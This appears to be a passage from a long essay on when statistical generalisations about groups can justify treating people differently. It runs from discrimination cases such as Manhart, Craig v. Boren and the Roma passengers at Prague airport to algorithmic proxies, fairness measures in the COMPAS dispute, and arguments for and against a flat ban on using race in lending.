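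Suppose a warehouse needs people who can lift 30 kilograms. If it rejects women because most women are weaker than most men, it discriminates directly, even though the generalisation is true. If it instead asks every applicant to lift a 30-kilogram box, more women than men will fail, but it can defend the test by showing that the job involves lifting that much.

In an indirect discrimination case, the employer has to show that its rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Evidence that the rule predicts performance helps the employer show this. Under European law, employers generally can't justify direct discrimination this way. The main exception in employment is a genuine occupational requirement, which Kelly-Lyth (2023) describes as a high bar in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*.

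Lawyers often separate direct from indirect discrimination by asking whether the rule itself refers to a protected characteristic. Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, propose asking whether the decision-maker counted the characteristic as a reason for treating the person badly. An employer who rejects women because he expects them to be absent plainly counted their sex as a reason. It is harder to say this of a model that learned to give women lower scores without anyone at the company noticing.

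### Women's pensions

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power paid retired men and women the same monthly pension. Because women lived longer on average and so collected more payments, the department took 14.84 per cent more from their wages. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work.

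Nobody disputed that women live longer on average. But Title VII forbids discrimination against "any individual" because of sex, and many women die younger than the average man. Suppose a man paid 100 dollars a month toward a pension and a woman on the same salary paid 114.84 dollars. Over 30 years she would pay about 5,340 dollars more, and if she then died at the same age as the average man, she would get nothing for the extra money.

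The department replied that equal contributions would make men subsidise women. It had about 10,000 male and 2,000 female employees, so in this example a common rate of about $102.50 would raise the same money. Each man would pay $2.50 more and each woman about $12.30 less. The Court accepted that there would be a subsidy but did not think it unfair, because lower-risk people always subsidise higher-risk people in group insurance. For example, unmarried workers help to pay for the pensions of married ones. Actuaries could also find differences in lifespan between races, but the Court thought a law meant to make race irrelevant at work could not allow lower take-home pay on that basis.

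The Court added that men's heavier smoking might explain a significant part of the gap in lifespan. If so, the department was partly using sex as a proxy for smoking, which it could have asked about. Finally, the department cited cost, but under Title VII an employer cannot justify discrimination by showing that one sex is more expensive to provide for.

The U.S. Supreme Court refused to order refunds, however, because pension managers could reasonably have believed their tables made the practice lawful. It also said an employer could set aside equal sums for everyone and let each retiree buy the largest pension available on the open market, where insurers might still price by sex. Five years later, in *Arizona v. Norris*, the Court ruled that employers could not themselves offer women smaller monthly pensions for the same contributions.

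### Young men and beer

Title VII applies to employers. When an American state classifies people by sex, the Constitution sets a different test that statistics can more easily satisfy. The classification must be substantially related to an important government objective, so an accurate enough generalisation might pass.

Oklahoma let women buy beer with 3.2 per cent alcohol at 18 but made men wait until 21, and defended the difference as a road-safety measure. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court accepted that aim but found the evidence too weak to justify the rule. The most relevant figures showed that police had arrested 2 per cent of men and 0.18 per cent of women aged 18 to 20 for drink-driving.

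| | Young men | Young women |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the example | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Arrested for drink-driving | 200 | 18 |
| Not arrested | 9,800 | 9,982 |

In Craig v. Boren (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy low-alcohol beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Young men were about 11 times as likely as young women to be arrested for drink-driving, but only about 2% of young men had been arrested, and the law restricted all of them. The ratio compares the two groups but does not show how many members of either group fit the generalisation. The Court called the fit between being male and drink-driving "unduly tenuous."

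Arrests also miss drivers whom the police never catch. The Court suspected that arrest figures exaggerated the difference between the sexes, because officers might arrest a reckless young man but escort a young woman home. A roadside survey in Oklahoma City supports that suspicion: among drivers under 20, 16.5 per cent of the men and 11.4 per cent of the women had drunk alcohol in the previous two hours, a ratio of about 1.4, compared with 11 for arrests. The law was also easy to get round, since it banned selling the beer to young men but didn't ban them from drinking it, so an 18-year-old woman could buy it for her boyfriend.

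The figure of 98 in 100 is not enough to decide the case. Serious harms are usually rare, so most rules meant to prevent them restrict mainly harmless people. By the same arrest figures, refusing beer to *everyone* under 21 would misjudge about 99 in 100, yet every American state now sets the drinking age at 21. American courts review age distinctions much more leniently than sex distinctions. Oklahoma lost because its statistics were too weak to justify a rule based on sex, though they might have justified one based on age.

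### Roma passengers at Prague airport

In July 2001 Britain stationed immigration officers at Prague airport to stop people from flying to the United Kingdom to claim asylum. The vast majority of Czech asylum seekers were Roma. On about 50 days between January and April 2002, an observer for the European Roma Rights Centre watched the passengers for most British flights. Officers turned away 68 of 78 Roma passengers and 14 of 6,170 others. They took 80 per cent of the Roma aside for a second interview, compared with less than 1 per cent of the rest.

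Most of the judges in the Court of Appeal saw no racial discrimination in this, because they thought the officers distrusted these passengers as likely asylum seekers, not as Roma. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, disagreed in 2004. Lady Hale, who gave the main judgment on this point, found that the officers distrusted the passengers because they were Roma. That was direct discrimination, however good the officers' reasons were. British law did not allow accurate statistics to justify direct discrimination, so acting on a stereotype could be unlawful even if the stereotype was true.

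Lady Hale conceded that many people would find this contrary to common sense. Officers had to ask everyone the same standard questions and could press further only when a passenger's own answers gave them a reason. This takes time and may catch fewer people than concentrating on the group with the most asylum seekers.

She also wrote that the law's whole point was to have each person treated as an individual. That sounds like the general objection to judging people by their group, but British discrimination law applied only to listed characteristics, so the officers could still distrust anyone with a one-way ticket.

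The ban on ethnic generalisations had an exception. The Race Relations Act let ministers authorise immigration officers to discriminate by nationality or ethnic origin, and a minister had recently done so for a list of groups that included Roma. The government could have argued that this authorisation covered the Prague operation, but instead it maintained that the officers had not relied on it and had not discriminated at all.

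### Sex, age and insurance in Europe

A 2004 EU directive required insurers to charge men and women the same, but it let member states exempt insurers where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Every member state let life insurers take sex into account. *Injustice by Generalization* notes that actuarial tables show men to be a significantly higher risk for life insurance. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats and two individuals challenged Belgium's exemption. In 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union declared the directive's exemption invalid from 21 December 2012.

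The judges reasoned that the directive treated men and women as being in comparable situations, so an exemption with no end date worked against the directive's purpose. They did not find the statistics false. Their argument is narrower than the one in *Manhart* because it depends on what the legislature had already decided about the two sexes.

The treatment of age shows how much depends on who counts as comparable. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) explained that insurers could still use age and disability, which EU law did not regulate in insurance. A proposed directive would have continued to allow this, on the ground that two people of different ages are not in a comparable situation when they buy life insurance. But men and women also differ in average lifespan, and some 60-year-olds outlive some 30-year-olds.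 Treating men and women as comparable, but not people of different ages, is therefore a choice about which generalisations to allow. That choice needs a separate justification, such as the fact that most people pass through every age.

According to the European Commission, insurers may use features that correlate with sex if these are "true risk factors in their own right." A motor insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, even though men drive more powerful cars on average. It may not base its price on the driver's height or weight, which would mostly serve as a proxy for sex. Insurers may still use sex to calculate their total reserves and target their advertising. A health insurer may also take into account that a family history of breast cancer raises a woman's risk more than a man's.

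Occupational pensions fall under a separate directive, which allows men and women to receive different benefits when actuarial data justify it. Europe therefore forbids pricing by sex in policies individuals buy but allows it in some employer pensions. *Manhart* forbids it in employer pensions but not on the open market.

### How far accuracy can justify a model

An employer can discriminate indirectly by using a model that never receives a protected characteristic. An applicant has to show that using the model puts her group at a disadvantage, and the employer then has to justify using it. Kelly-Lyth points out that saving money alone is unlikely to be a good enough aim, but finding competent staff would be. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker expects employers to meet the other requirements for justification easily, because an accurate model will usually predict better than any human alternative.

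Kelly-Lyth doubts that predictive accuracy should matter so much. In her example, a company trains a model on its past successful applicants. The model gives higher scores to people who speak slowly, use active verbs and play certain sports, and high scorers do go on to earn good reviews and quick promotions. Women tend to score lower. But if the managers who write the reviews favour men, the model is predicting whom those managers like. Its accuracy in testing then reflects existing inequality and does not show that it picks the more competent applicants.

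She suggests courts could hold that preserving an unequal status quo, for instance by selecting for "culture fit," is not a legitimate aim. Or they could require the employer to explain why speaking slowly should matter for the job. Hacker reads the existing European cases as not requiring such explanations, but Kelly-Lyth replies that the legislation doesn't prevent courts from asking for them.

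Employers must also use the least discriminatory option that does the job. Kelly-Lyth argues that they should switch to an equally accurate and less biased model if one is reasonably available. That could matter a good deal, because Höltgen and Oliver often found pairs of models that were almost equally accurate but treated men and women quite differently. Comparing the options can also favour automation, since a biased model may be less biased than the managers it replaces.

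In a case about a food-delivery platform, a court looked closely at the design of a model that ranked riders partly by their attendance. *Counterfactual fairness* reports that the platform protected the scores of riders who had an accident at work or whose app failed, but not of riders who were absent for certain other reasons. Since the platform could make allowances for some absences, the court concluded that it ignored the others by choice and not because of a technical limitation.

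### When a proxy counts as the characteristic itself

Most scholars have treated algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue that this view is too narrow, because some biased models in common use may discriminate directly. The difference matters because a company that discriminates directly generally cannot defend its model by showing that it is accurate.

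European courts recognise two forms of direct discrimination that do not require an openly discriminatory rule. In one, a protected characteristic influences the decision-maker's thinking, perhaps unconsciously. This form is hard to apply to a model because judges developed it case by case for human minds. In the other, the decision-maker relies on a feature that is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic, as pregnancy is to sex. Neither form requires an intention to discriminate. American law is narrower because disparate treatment requires either intent or an explicit classification.

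Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, turn the second form into a test with two parts:

- **Proxy capacity:** a feature, or a combination of features, is inextricably linked to a protected characteristic.
- **Proxy use:** the model applies that feature in a way that significantly influences the person's worse result.

British courts treat a proxy as directly discriminatory only when it corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh*, a council let people of state pension age swim for free. That age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so a man of 61 had to pay and a woman of 61 did not. The rule mentioned only pensions and did not harm men over 65, but everyone disadvantaged by the different ages was a man, so the correspondence with sex was exact.

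The EU's court has been less strict. It held that a ban on all visible signs of belief at work is not direct discrimination, since anyone may have a belief. But a ban on only large, conspicuous signs may well be direct discrimination, even though a few people might wear one for political reasons, because some religions require a head covering. Weerts and colleagues think the cases mostly fit a further test of whether the person would have had the feature *but for* the protected characteristic. Where same-sex couples cannot marry, a gay couple could say that they would be married but for their sexual orientation, so a credit model that gives married people higher scores would directly discriminate against them.

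By this standard, a strong correlation is not enough. In the earlier hiring example, an applicant's school was a good guide to whether they belonged to Karl's group or Ida's, but some applicants who lost points for their school belonged to Karl's group. A British court would probably treat this as a case of indirect discrimination, which the employer could try to justify. Similarly, the EU's court has refused to treat a person's country of birth as inextricably linked to their ethnic origin.

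Several features can also form such a link together when none does alone. Suppose a school admitted only boys until a certain year. Having gone there does not reveal a person's sex, but having gone there and being over a certain age does. A model with a thousand inputs could find many such combinations, and it is unclear how complicated a combination courts would consider.

Weerts and colleagues looked for proxies in a well-known data set from the 1994 American census. The link between sex and a person's relationship to the head of the household was only 0.27 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (interchangeable). But two of the possible answers, "husband" and "wife," almost perfectly reveal a person's sex, so a developer who checked only the overall score would have missed these proxies. The data also contained 23 people from Laos, all recorded in the same racial category. The researchers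 doubt that a court would accept this link, because the number is so small and nothing suggests that those people would have come from elsewhere if their race had been different.

A developer can check for proxy use by changing the suspect feature and seeing whether the score changes. A feature that is only part of the background does not count. In one British case, a manager dismissed an employee after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that he would not have dismissed her if she had not been a woman, but the tribunal held that the reason was the break-up and not her sex.

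Weerts and colleagues intend the test for finding clear violations, and a model that passes it may still be unlawful. The test also requires imagining the same person with a different sex or race. Some philosophers and social scientists think this makes little sense, because race shapes so much of a person's life. A more practical worry is that a ban without a justification stage protects everyone equally. If a lender added sex to its model to stop overestimating women's risk, it would directly discriminate against some men by giving them worse scores because they are men.

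### American and European rules in 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The order's main argument is that such liability pushes employers to consider race to balance their results. But an employer can also avoid liability by dropping a rule that does not predict performance. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive its funding.

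The executive order cannot repeal the disparate impact provision that Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, so workers can still sue, and states can still enforce their own laws. But the order removes much of the federal pressure on companies whose models use proxies. If a model disadvantages Black applicants through a proxy that nobody chose for that purpose, that is usually not disparate treatment under American law, and federal agencies now have little interest in its impact. The order doesn't affect the ban on using race itself, however accurate the resulting predictions.

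Researchers are getting better at measuring the unjustified disparities that disparate-impact law targets. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for estimating them. It would flag a hiring process that favours members of one group over similarly qualified members of another, whether or not anyone considered group membership.

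In the EU, the bans on direct and indirect discrimination remain the basic rules. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for developers without changing the definitions of discrimination. It classes systems for hiring, consumer credit scoring, and life and health insurance pricing as high-risk, and requires their developers to examine training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. It also lets them process sensitive data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct these biases. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months.

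A rejected applicant still has to find out enough about a model to challenge it. Automation should make this easier, because a company can test a model in ways it cannot test a manager, but companies seldom reveal how their models work. Kelly-Lyth points to two provisions of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions, and Article 22 requires safeguards for such decisions.

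### People harmed through unlisted features

Some Dutch car insurers charged customers more if their apartment number included a letter, as in 4A or 20C. In *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, first published in 2022, Janneke Gerards and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius use this example to show a gap in the law. An apartment number is not a protected characteristic, so the surcharge is not direct discrimination. It is not indirect discrimination either, unless people in such apartments disproportionately belong to a protected group. The surcharge may still be unfair, for instance if most of the people who pay it are already poor.

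Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, warned that AI systems could create new classes of people whom most discrimination statutes do not protect. Borrowers refused a loan because of how they scroll through a form would be one such class.

One remedy is an open list of protected grounds, like the one in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which prohibits discrimination on several named grounds "or other status." That phrase might cover almost anything, but a law that covers every possible feature has to let decision-makers justify their decisions, or it becomes a blanket ban on treating people differently. The European Convention on Human Rights also has an open list, so it allows an objective justification even for differences in treatment that British law would count as direct discrimination. Under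 such a law, the Dutch customer could demand a reason for the surcharge, but the insurer could answer with accurate claims data.

Zuiderveen Borgesius prefers rules for particular sectors, because an unfair insurance premium and an unfair police search raise different problems. For example, an American statute limits health insurers to a few pricing factors, so an insurer could not charge people more because their apartment number contains a letter, whether or not they belong to a protected group.

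## Conditions under which a group generalisation might be justified

Lists of protected attributes miss some treatment that may be unfair, such as the Dutch surcharge, and cover some that few people mind, such as higher premiums for young drivers. In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) uses cases of both kinds to argue that the line between protected and unprotected attributes has no "fundamental normative significance."

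Hinsch accepts that the lists make historical sense, since they name the groups that have suffered most visibly. But a list does not explain what was wrong with how those groups were treated. Someone who answers that they are unjustly disadvantaged has to say which inequalities are unjust, and may end up defining discrimination as the wrongful treatment of people who suffer discrimination. The same attribute can also be a good reason for a decision in one setting and a bad reason in another. *Differences That Make a Difference*, Hinsch's earlier chapter on the subject, gives the example of casting a Black actor as Martin Luther King.

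Hinsch therefore looks at burdens. On his definition, a practice is discriminatory when it picks people out by personal characteristics and puts unreasonable burdens on them as a result. He sets four conditions for using a model to select people:

1. Its users have a legitimate purpose, and the outcome they predict matters for that purpose, as repayment does for a loan.
2. Its predictions are equally reliable across demographic groups.
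3. The burdens on individuals are proportionate to what the model achieves.
4. Those burdens are compatible with a just distribution of benefits and burdens across society.

A model that relies on a group generalisation can be procedurally fair and still produce injustice, because procedural fairness concerns the generalisation's purpose and reliability, while justice concerns the burdens it imposes and how they are distributed.

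Hinsch thinks a feature is relevant to a statistical prediction if it correlates with the outcome, so a person's sex may count for or against them if it improves the prediction. Many people would also require a fair employer to consider only what contributes to good work, such as training and experience, but Hinsch thinks that standard does not suit statistical prediction. The argument does not exempt race, so a lender whose model uses race could pass the tests of procedural fairness. Any reason for the lender to stop using race would have to come from the burdens that doing so imposes.

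### Equal reliability and unequal errors

Hinsch uses "equal reliability" to mean equal *predictive values*. The share of people flagged by the model who have the outcome is the same in each group, and so is the share of unflagged people who lack it. Many critics of predictive models look instead at error rates, which are the *false positive rate* (the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags) and the *false negative rate* (the share of people with the outcome whom it does not flag).

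Suppose a model predicts which defendants the police will arrest again within two years. Groups A and B each have 1,000 defendants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged as high risk | 600, of whom 360 rearrested (60%) | 200, of whom 120 rearrested (60%) |
| Not flagged | 400, of whom 40 rearrested (10%) | 800, of whom 80 rearrested (10%) |
| False positive rate | 240 of 600 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
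| False negative rate | 40 of 400 (10%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

A flag is equally strong evidence in both groups, so the predictive values are equal. But among people who stay out of trouble, members of group A are four times as likely to get a flag. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "false positive rate" for the share of flagged people who lack the outcome, which is 40 per cent in both groups.)

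The dispute over COMPAS has this structure. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had classed Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Defenders of COMPAS replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Both claims can be true, as they are in the table, so the two sides could agree on the figures and still disagree about which figure measures fairness.

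A short calculation shows why the developers could not simply satisfy everyone. Let *f* be the share of a group that the model flags. If the police rearrest 60 per cent of the people it flags and 10 per cent of the others, then:

base rate = 0.6 × f + 0.1 × (1 − f)

The model must flag 60 per cent of Group A, where the base rate is 40 per cent, and 20 per cent of the other group, where it is 20 per cent. Two-fifths of the flags are mistaken in both groups. Group A therefore has three times as many mistaken flags and fewer innocent people, so an innocent person in Group A is more likely to be flagged.

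Equal error rates, by contrast, make flags less reliable in the group with the lower base rate. The credit score with Charpentier's error rates made mistakes equally often in both groups of borrowers, but most of its flags in that group were wrong, compared with about a quarter in the other. In 2016 Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Chouldechova, showed that when base rates differ, no imperfect model can have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags.

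### Why Hinsch chooses predictive values

Many researchers conclude that no realistic model can be fair in every sense. Hinsch thinks this conclusion gives companies too much freedom. If two measures of fairness are equally valid, a developer can choose the one that is cheaper to satisfy and then certify its own product as fair, which he calls "fairness shopping."

His main argument is that the false positive rate describes people whose outcome is already known, whereas a judge has to decide before finding out. Before the model runs, a random member of group B has an 8 per cent chance of being mistakenly flagged. Once the model has flagged that person, the chance that the flag is mistaken is 40 per cent. The judge should use the 40 per cent figure because it takes into account that the defendant has been flagged, which the judge already knows.

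He also argues that error rates are ambiguous. The gap between 40 and 10 per cent in the table comes entirely from the base rates. Even when error rates are equal, a flag can mean different things in the two groups, as with the credit score. So anyone who finds unequal error rates has to check the predictive values before blaming the model. In an earlier chapter, Hinsch built an index of fairness from detection rates and false positive rates, which he now calls a mistake.

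Hinsch considers a passenger who knows that he is not carrying a bomb. The false positive rate is the right measure of this man's risk at the security gate. Hinsch replies that airport staff cannot be required to always act on what passengers know about themselves. That seems right about how an officer should treat a flagged passenger, but it is less convincing about which system the airport should install. The people who choose the system can learn from past records that innocent members of one group face four times the risk of innocent members of another, without knowing who is innocent today.

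Hinsch says that unequal error rates raise questions of distributive justice even when the procedure is fair. To some extent, he has reclassified the complaint. The classification matters in practice because a regulator who certified only procedural fairness would approve the model in the table without discussing its error rates.

One problem with requiring equal predictive values is that it can rule out using the same cut-off for everyone. Suppose a model flags everyone whose risk of rearrest is above 50 per cent. In one group, half of the flagged people have a risk of 80 per cent and half a risk of 60, so the police rearrest 70 per cent of them. In another group, a quarter have a risk of 80 per cent and the rest a risk of 60, so the police rearrest 65 per cent. The predictive values differ even though each score corresponds to the same risk in both groups. Hinsch allows for small differences,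 but larger ones would force the developer to lower the cut-off for the first group or raise it for the second.

The other problem is deciding which groups to compare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hu points out that an imperfect score cannot mean the same thing for every group. A score that is equally reliable for men and women may be less reliable for women over fifty who rent. Hinsch asks for equality across all demographic groups, but a model with a thousand inputs defines more groups than anyone could check. Somebody has to choose which groups matter, and race and sex would surely be among them. The requirement therefore still depends on a list of attributes, even if the list is now used to choose comparisons rather than to exclude inputs.

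### Errors as a sign of unequal care

Hinsch and the philosopher Brian Hedden think a fair score is equally good evidence about everyone. Defenders of error-rate measures often have a different idea of fairness. Babic and Johnson King, for example, think it requires caring equally about each group, and they look at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In the table, group A has 240 false positives and 40 false negatives, a ratio of six to one, while group B has 80 of each. A court that used this model would in effect accept six mistaken flags in group A for every future offender it missed, but only one in group B.

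That looks like unequal concern, and Babic and Johnson King treat it as evidence of unfairness unless someone can explain it. Hellman is more cautious because the ratio also depends on the base rate, so the court may have weighed the two errors identically in both groups and still arrived at these figures. She sees the difference as a reason to investigate.

Whether the generalisation is justified also depends on what happens to the people flagged. If the court sends them to prison, the 240 innocent people in group A have a serious complaint. If it offers them help with housing, people flagged by mistake may be glad of it, and the people the model missed lose out. Equal predictive values don't reflect this difference, since they are the same in both cases. Hinsch would treat it as a question of proportionate burdens.

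Under Lazar and Stone's more modest test, a model is unfair if it works less well for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it for that group without making it unreasonably worse for others. This gives developers something definite to do, though it leaves open how much worse is unreasonable.

### When the recorded outcome is itself biased

All these measures rely on the recorded outcome being true. Suppose 80 unflagged people in group B reoffended but the police missed them. The records would still show that 10 per cent of unflagged people in each group were rearrested, but the true reoffending rate among those in group B would be 20 per cent (160 out of 800). The court wants to know about reoffending, and the predictive values are equal only for rearrest.

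Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, use this gap to answer the common objection that fairness requirements make predictions less accurate, so that courts release more people who go on to commit crimes. Because COMPAS is a trade secret, they trained similar models on the data that ProPublica had published. They then compared the most accurate model with one adjusted to classify Black and non-Black defendants as low risk at almost the same rate.

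Measured against the recorded outcome, accuracy fell by 30.93 per cent for Black defendants and 4.51 per cent for others. They then checked both models against follow-up records:

| | Most accurate model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants wrongly classed as high risk | 63 | 2 |
| Black defendants wrongly classed as low risk | 107 | 250 |
| Other defendants wrongly classed as high risk | 27 | 1 |
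| Other defendants wrongly classed as low risk | 124 | 171 |

The adjusted model is worse at predicting arrests, which Cofone and Khern-am-nuai do not dispute, but they argue that arrests are a biased measure of crime. They cite figures in which Black Americans make up 29 per cent of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5 per cent of people who use illegal drugs. A model trained on such records is partly predicting what the police will do, so a loss of accuracy in predicting arrests may not make the public less safe.

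This is a good reason not to read a loss of measured accuracy as an increase in crime, but it does not show that the real harm is small. Nobody has measured reoffending directly, and at least some of the 143 additional Black defendants whom the adjusted model wrongly classed as low risk had presumably committed the offences for which the police arrested them. The adjusted model also classed 204 fewer Black defendants and 73 fewer others as high risk, so it narrowed the gap between the groups largely by flagging far fewer people. That may be a good policy, but it needs a separate justification, such as evidence that courts detain too many people. As with predictive policing, the argument about arrests is strongest for drug offences.

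Khern-am-nuai and Leying Zou had found a similar pattern in American mortgage applications. Their adjusted model approved 12,494 Black applicants, compared with 4,722 under the ordinary model, and overall accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points. But the models had learned from lenders' past decisions, not from whether borrowers repaid, so accuracy meant agreement with those lenders. If a prejudiced lender had refused a reliable borrower, a model that also refused her was counted as correct.

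Hinsch assumes that a model's data are reliable and representative before he compares predictive values. For arrest data, that assumption may be harder to meet than any of his conditions.

### How much burden is too much

A fair procedure can still place too heavy a burden on some people. Hinsch's example is a low credit score that results from moving house often. A well-paid professional may hardly notice it, while someone with little money and education may be unable to recover. He therefore thinks the average burden is the wrong measure, and that the burden on the worst-off must be reasonable too. He doubts that philosophy can determine how much burden is reasonable and leaves that to common sense and a fair political process.

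Hinsch's condition about society as a whole covers outcomes that did not result from anyone's unfair decision. If men hold most senior management jobs, that may be unjust even if every promotion was fair. Senior managers make decisions that affect everyone, and their interests and experience influence those decisions. Hinsch thinks this supports something like proportional representation in such positions. He refuses to call the problem unfairness to a group, because that would mean a group could be treated unfairly even if none of its members were. The remedy may also lie outside the model, for instance in redistribution.

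For the lender whose model uses race, these conditions matter most and are also the least definite. Two officials could accept Hinsch's framework, agree on every figure, and still disagree about whether cheaper loans for everyone else justify refusing more Black applicants.

Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, would rely on harm alone and drop the requirement of equal reliability. He imagines a hospital whose model classifies tumours correctly for 99 per cent of majority patients and 95 per cent of minority patients. If the developers could not improve accuracy for the minority, they could still make the groups equal by misdiagnosing more of the majority, but this would hurt some patients and help none. Thomsen concludes that there is no moral reason to seek this kind of equality for its own sake, and he objects on the same grounds to requiring equal error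 rates or equal shares of positive results.

The objection also applies to equal predictive values. Hinsch could answer that he also requires a reasonable level of reliability, so a developer may not achieve equality by ruining a good model. But in the hospital's case he would still have to either call the better model unfair or say the gap is tolerable because nobody can close it. The second answer would bring him close to Lazar and Stone, who object only to gaps that developers could reasonably reduce.

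Thomsen can also explain why people prefer different measures in different cases. With tumours, either mistake hurts the patient, so patients want accuracy. With parole, a high-risk label hurts the prisoner even if it is correct, so prisoners care more about which kind of mistake the model makes. When a university has exactly 100 places, changing the model only changes who misses out, but that can still matter because rejection does more damage to someone with few other opportunities.

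The harm account can lead to different cut-offs for different people. Suppose officials count an offence they could have prevented as 3 units of harm and a needless detention as 2. They should then detain anyone whose risk is above 40 per cent, the point at which the expected harms are equal (0.4 × 3 = 0.6 × 2). If a poor defendant would lose her job and home if detained, they might count detaining her needlessly as 4.5 units, which would raise her cut-off to 60 per cent. Long defends a similar adjustment. Thomsen accepts that reducing harm will often mean openly treating groups differently. He also admits that developers will often lack the information they need. For example, there is no agreed way to measure harm in units like these.

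### Different standards for different settings

Binns doubts that one standard fits every decision. He draws on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that different areas of life have their own principles of distribution. A test is acceptable for a job but not for the right to vote, even if everyone has the same chance to take it. Binns suggests that hiring and insurance may call for equality of opportunity, whereas some public functions call for equal results. In airport security, for example, it may be important for social solidarity that officers do not search one group more than another, even if the groups differ in how often their members carry something dangerous.

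This conflicts with equal predictive values. Suppose officers choose which passengers to search by lottery, and 2 in 1,000 members of one group carry a banned item, compared with 1 in 1,000 members of another. A search is then twice as likely to find something in the first group, so being selected has a different predictive value in each. Hardly anyone would call the lottery unfair for that reason. Hinsch could say that his test doesn't apply to a lottery because a lottery predicts nothing. He could also object that extra searches of one group would burden it disproportionately. On either response, the lottery is acceptable for some reason other than equal predictive values.

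Hinsch's worry about fairness shopping applies to Binns's proposal if each company decides which kind of setting it is in, but much less if a legislature fixes the standard for each sector in advance, as American law does for health insurance prices. Hinsch agrees that the weight of a burden depends on its setting, so the remaining disagreement is over whether the setting can also change what counts as a fair procedure. The airport example is a good reason to think it can.

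Like Hinsch, Binns warns that developers may work from a fixed list of protected classes without considering why the law protects them or how they bear on the decision at hand.

### The case for a flat ban

Hinsch, Thomsen and Binns all leave someone to judge whether a given use of an attribute is acceptable. A legislature could instead forbid every use of race in lending, including harmless ones. The argument for such a ban does not require race to have a special moral status. A speed limit similarly works better than an instruction to drive sensibly, even though nothing morally important changes between 50 and 52 kilometres an hour.

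One reason for the ban is that decision-makers make mistakes. The employers in the quiz experiment by Bohren and colleagues offered Americans less because of a false belief about their scores. *Differences That Make a Difference* describes another common error, inferring from "most members of this group do it" that "most people who do it belong to this group." If 60 of the 100 people in a small group pay late, and 180 of the 900 people outside it do too, three-quarters of the late payers are outside the group. A trained model will not make that error, but biased records can still make its predictions wrong.

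Exceptions also attract people who want to discriminate. An employer who wants to exclude a group has a strong reason to claim that its members perform worse, and usually controls the data needed to test that claim. The British minister's authorisation to discriminate against Roma and other groups shows how officials can use an exception once it is in the law.

Allowing lenders to use race would also send a public message. Thomsen notes that when unequal treatment becomes known, members of the group may reasonably feel humiliated, and other people may take it as evidence that the group is inferior. A single use of race might be harmless if it stayed secret, but a law allowing it would be public. A lender weighing the costs and benefits of its model has no reason to count the humiliation and stigma, because they fall mostly on people who never applied for a loan.

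In an earlier chapter, *Differences That Make a Difference*, Hinsch points out that people reasonably disagree about which burdens are justified, so officials who had to enforce a general right against discrimination would reach different answers. Hinsch infers that legislatures should settle these rules, beyond a core of basic rights. Though Hinsch does not intend it, the same argument may give a legislature that wants consistent enforcement a further reason to choose a short list of forbidden attributes.

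Whether case-by-case judgement would do better than a ban depends on how accurate the regulator is. Suppose lenders propose 100 uses of race or sex, of which 30 would each bring a net benefit of 1 million dollars and 70 would each do 3 million dollars of net harm. A regulator that judges 80 per cent of each kind correctly approves 24 good proposals and 14 bad ones, for a net loss of 18 million dollars, so forbidding all 100 would be better. If the regulator judges 95 per cent of each kind correctly, it approves on average 28.5 good proposals and 3.5 bad ones, for a net gain of 18 million dollars, so case-by-case judgement would be better.

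The ban may harm the group it is meant to protect. In the lending data that Kelley and colleagues studied, leaving out sex made women look riskier than they were. Hinsch also argues that a ban is futile, because any rich set of data contains proxies for the missing attribute. This is a strong reason to doubt that a ban will equalise results, but it is weaker against the other reasons for a ban, which would still stop people from using race deliberately and avoid officially declaring race a fair ground for refusing someone.

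The best argument for judging cases individually is that a rule misdescribes some people. Following Aristotle, *Differences That Make a Difference* holds that officials should not act on a statistically sound profile if they know, or could easily find out, that it is wrong about the person in front of them. Hinsch thinks it is easy to exaggerate the risk that such exemptions will look partial, or that people will wrongly expect one for themselves, while Schauer weighs these risks differently. But a flat ban on using race still allows this sort of exemption, because it spares someone from a generalisation. The ban prevents only the opposite kind of exception, in which a lender counts an applicant's race against her.

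A legislature could forbid the use of an attribute by default and write narrow exceptions into the law for uses that someone other than the user has tested. Medicine is a better candidate for an exception than policing, because researchers could check the kidney formulas against direct measurements, while nobody can compare a risk score with a full record of who committed crimes. Lending falls in between, because repayment is easy to observe but only for people who got a loan.

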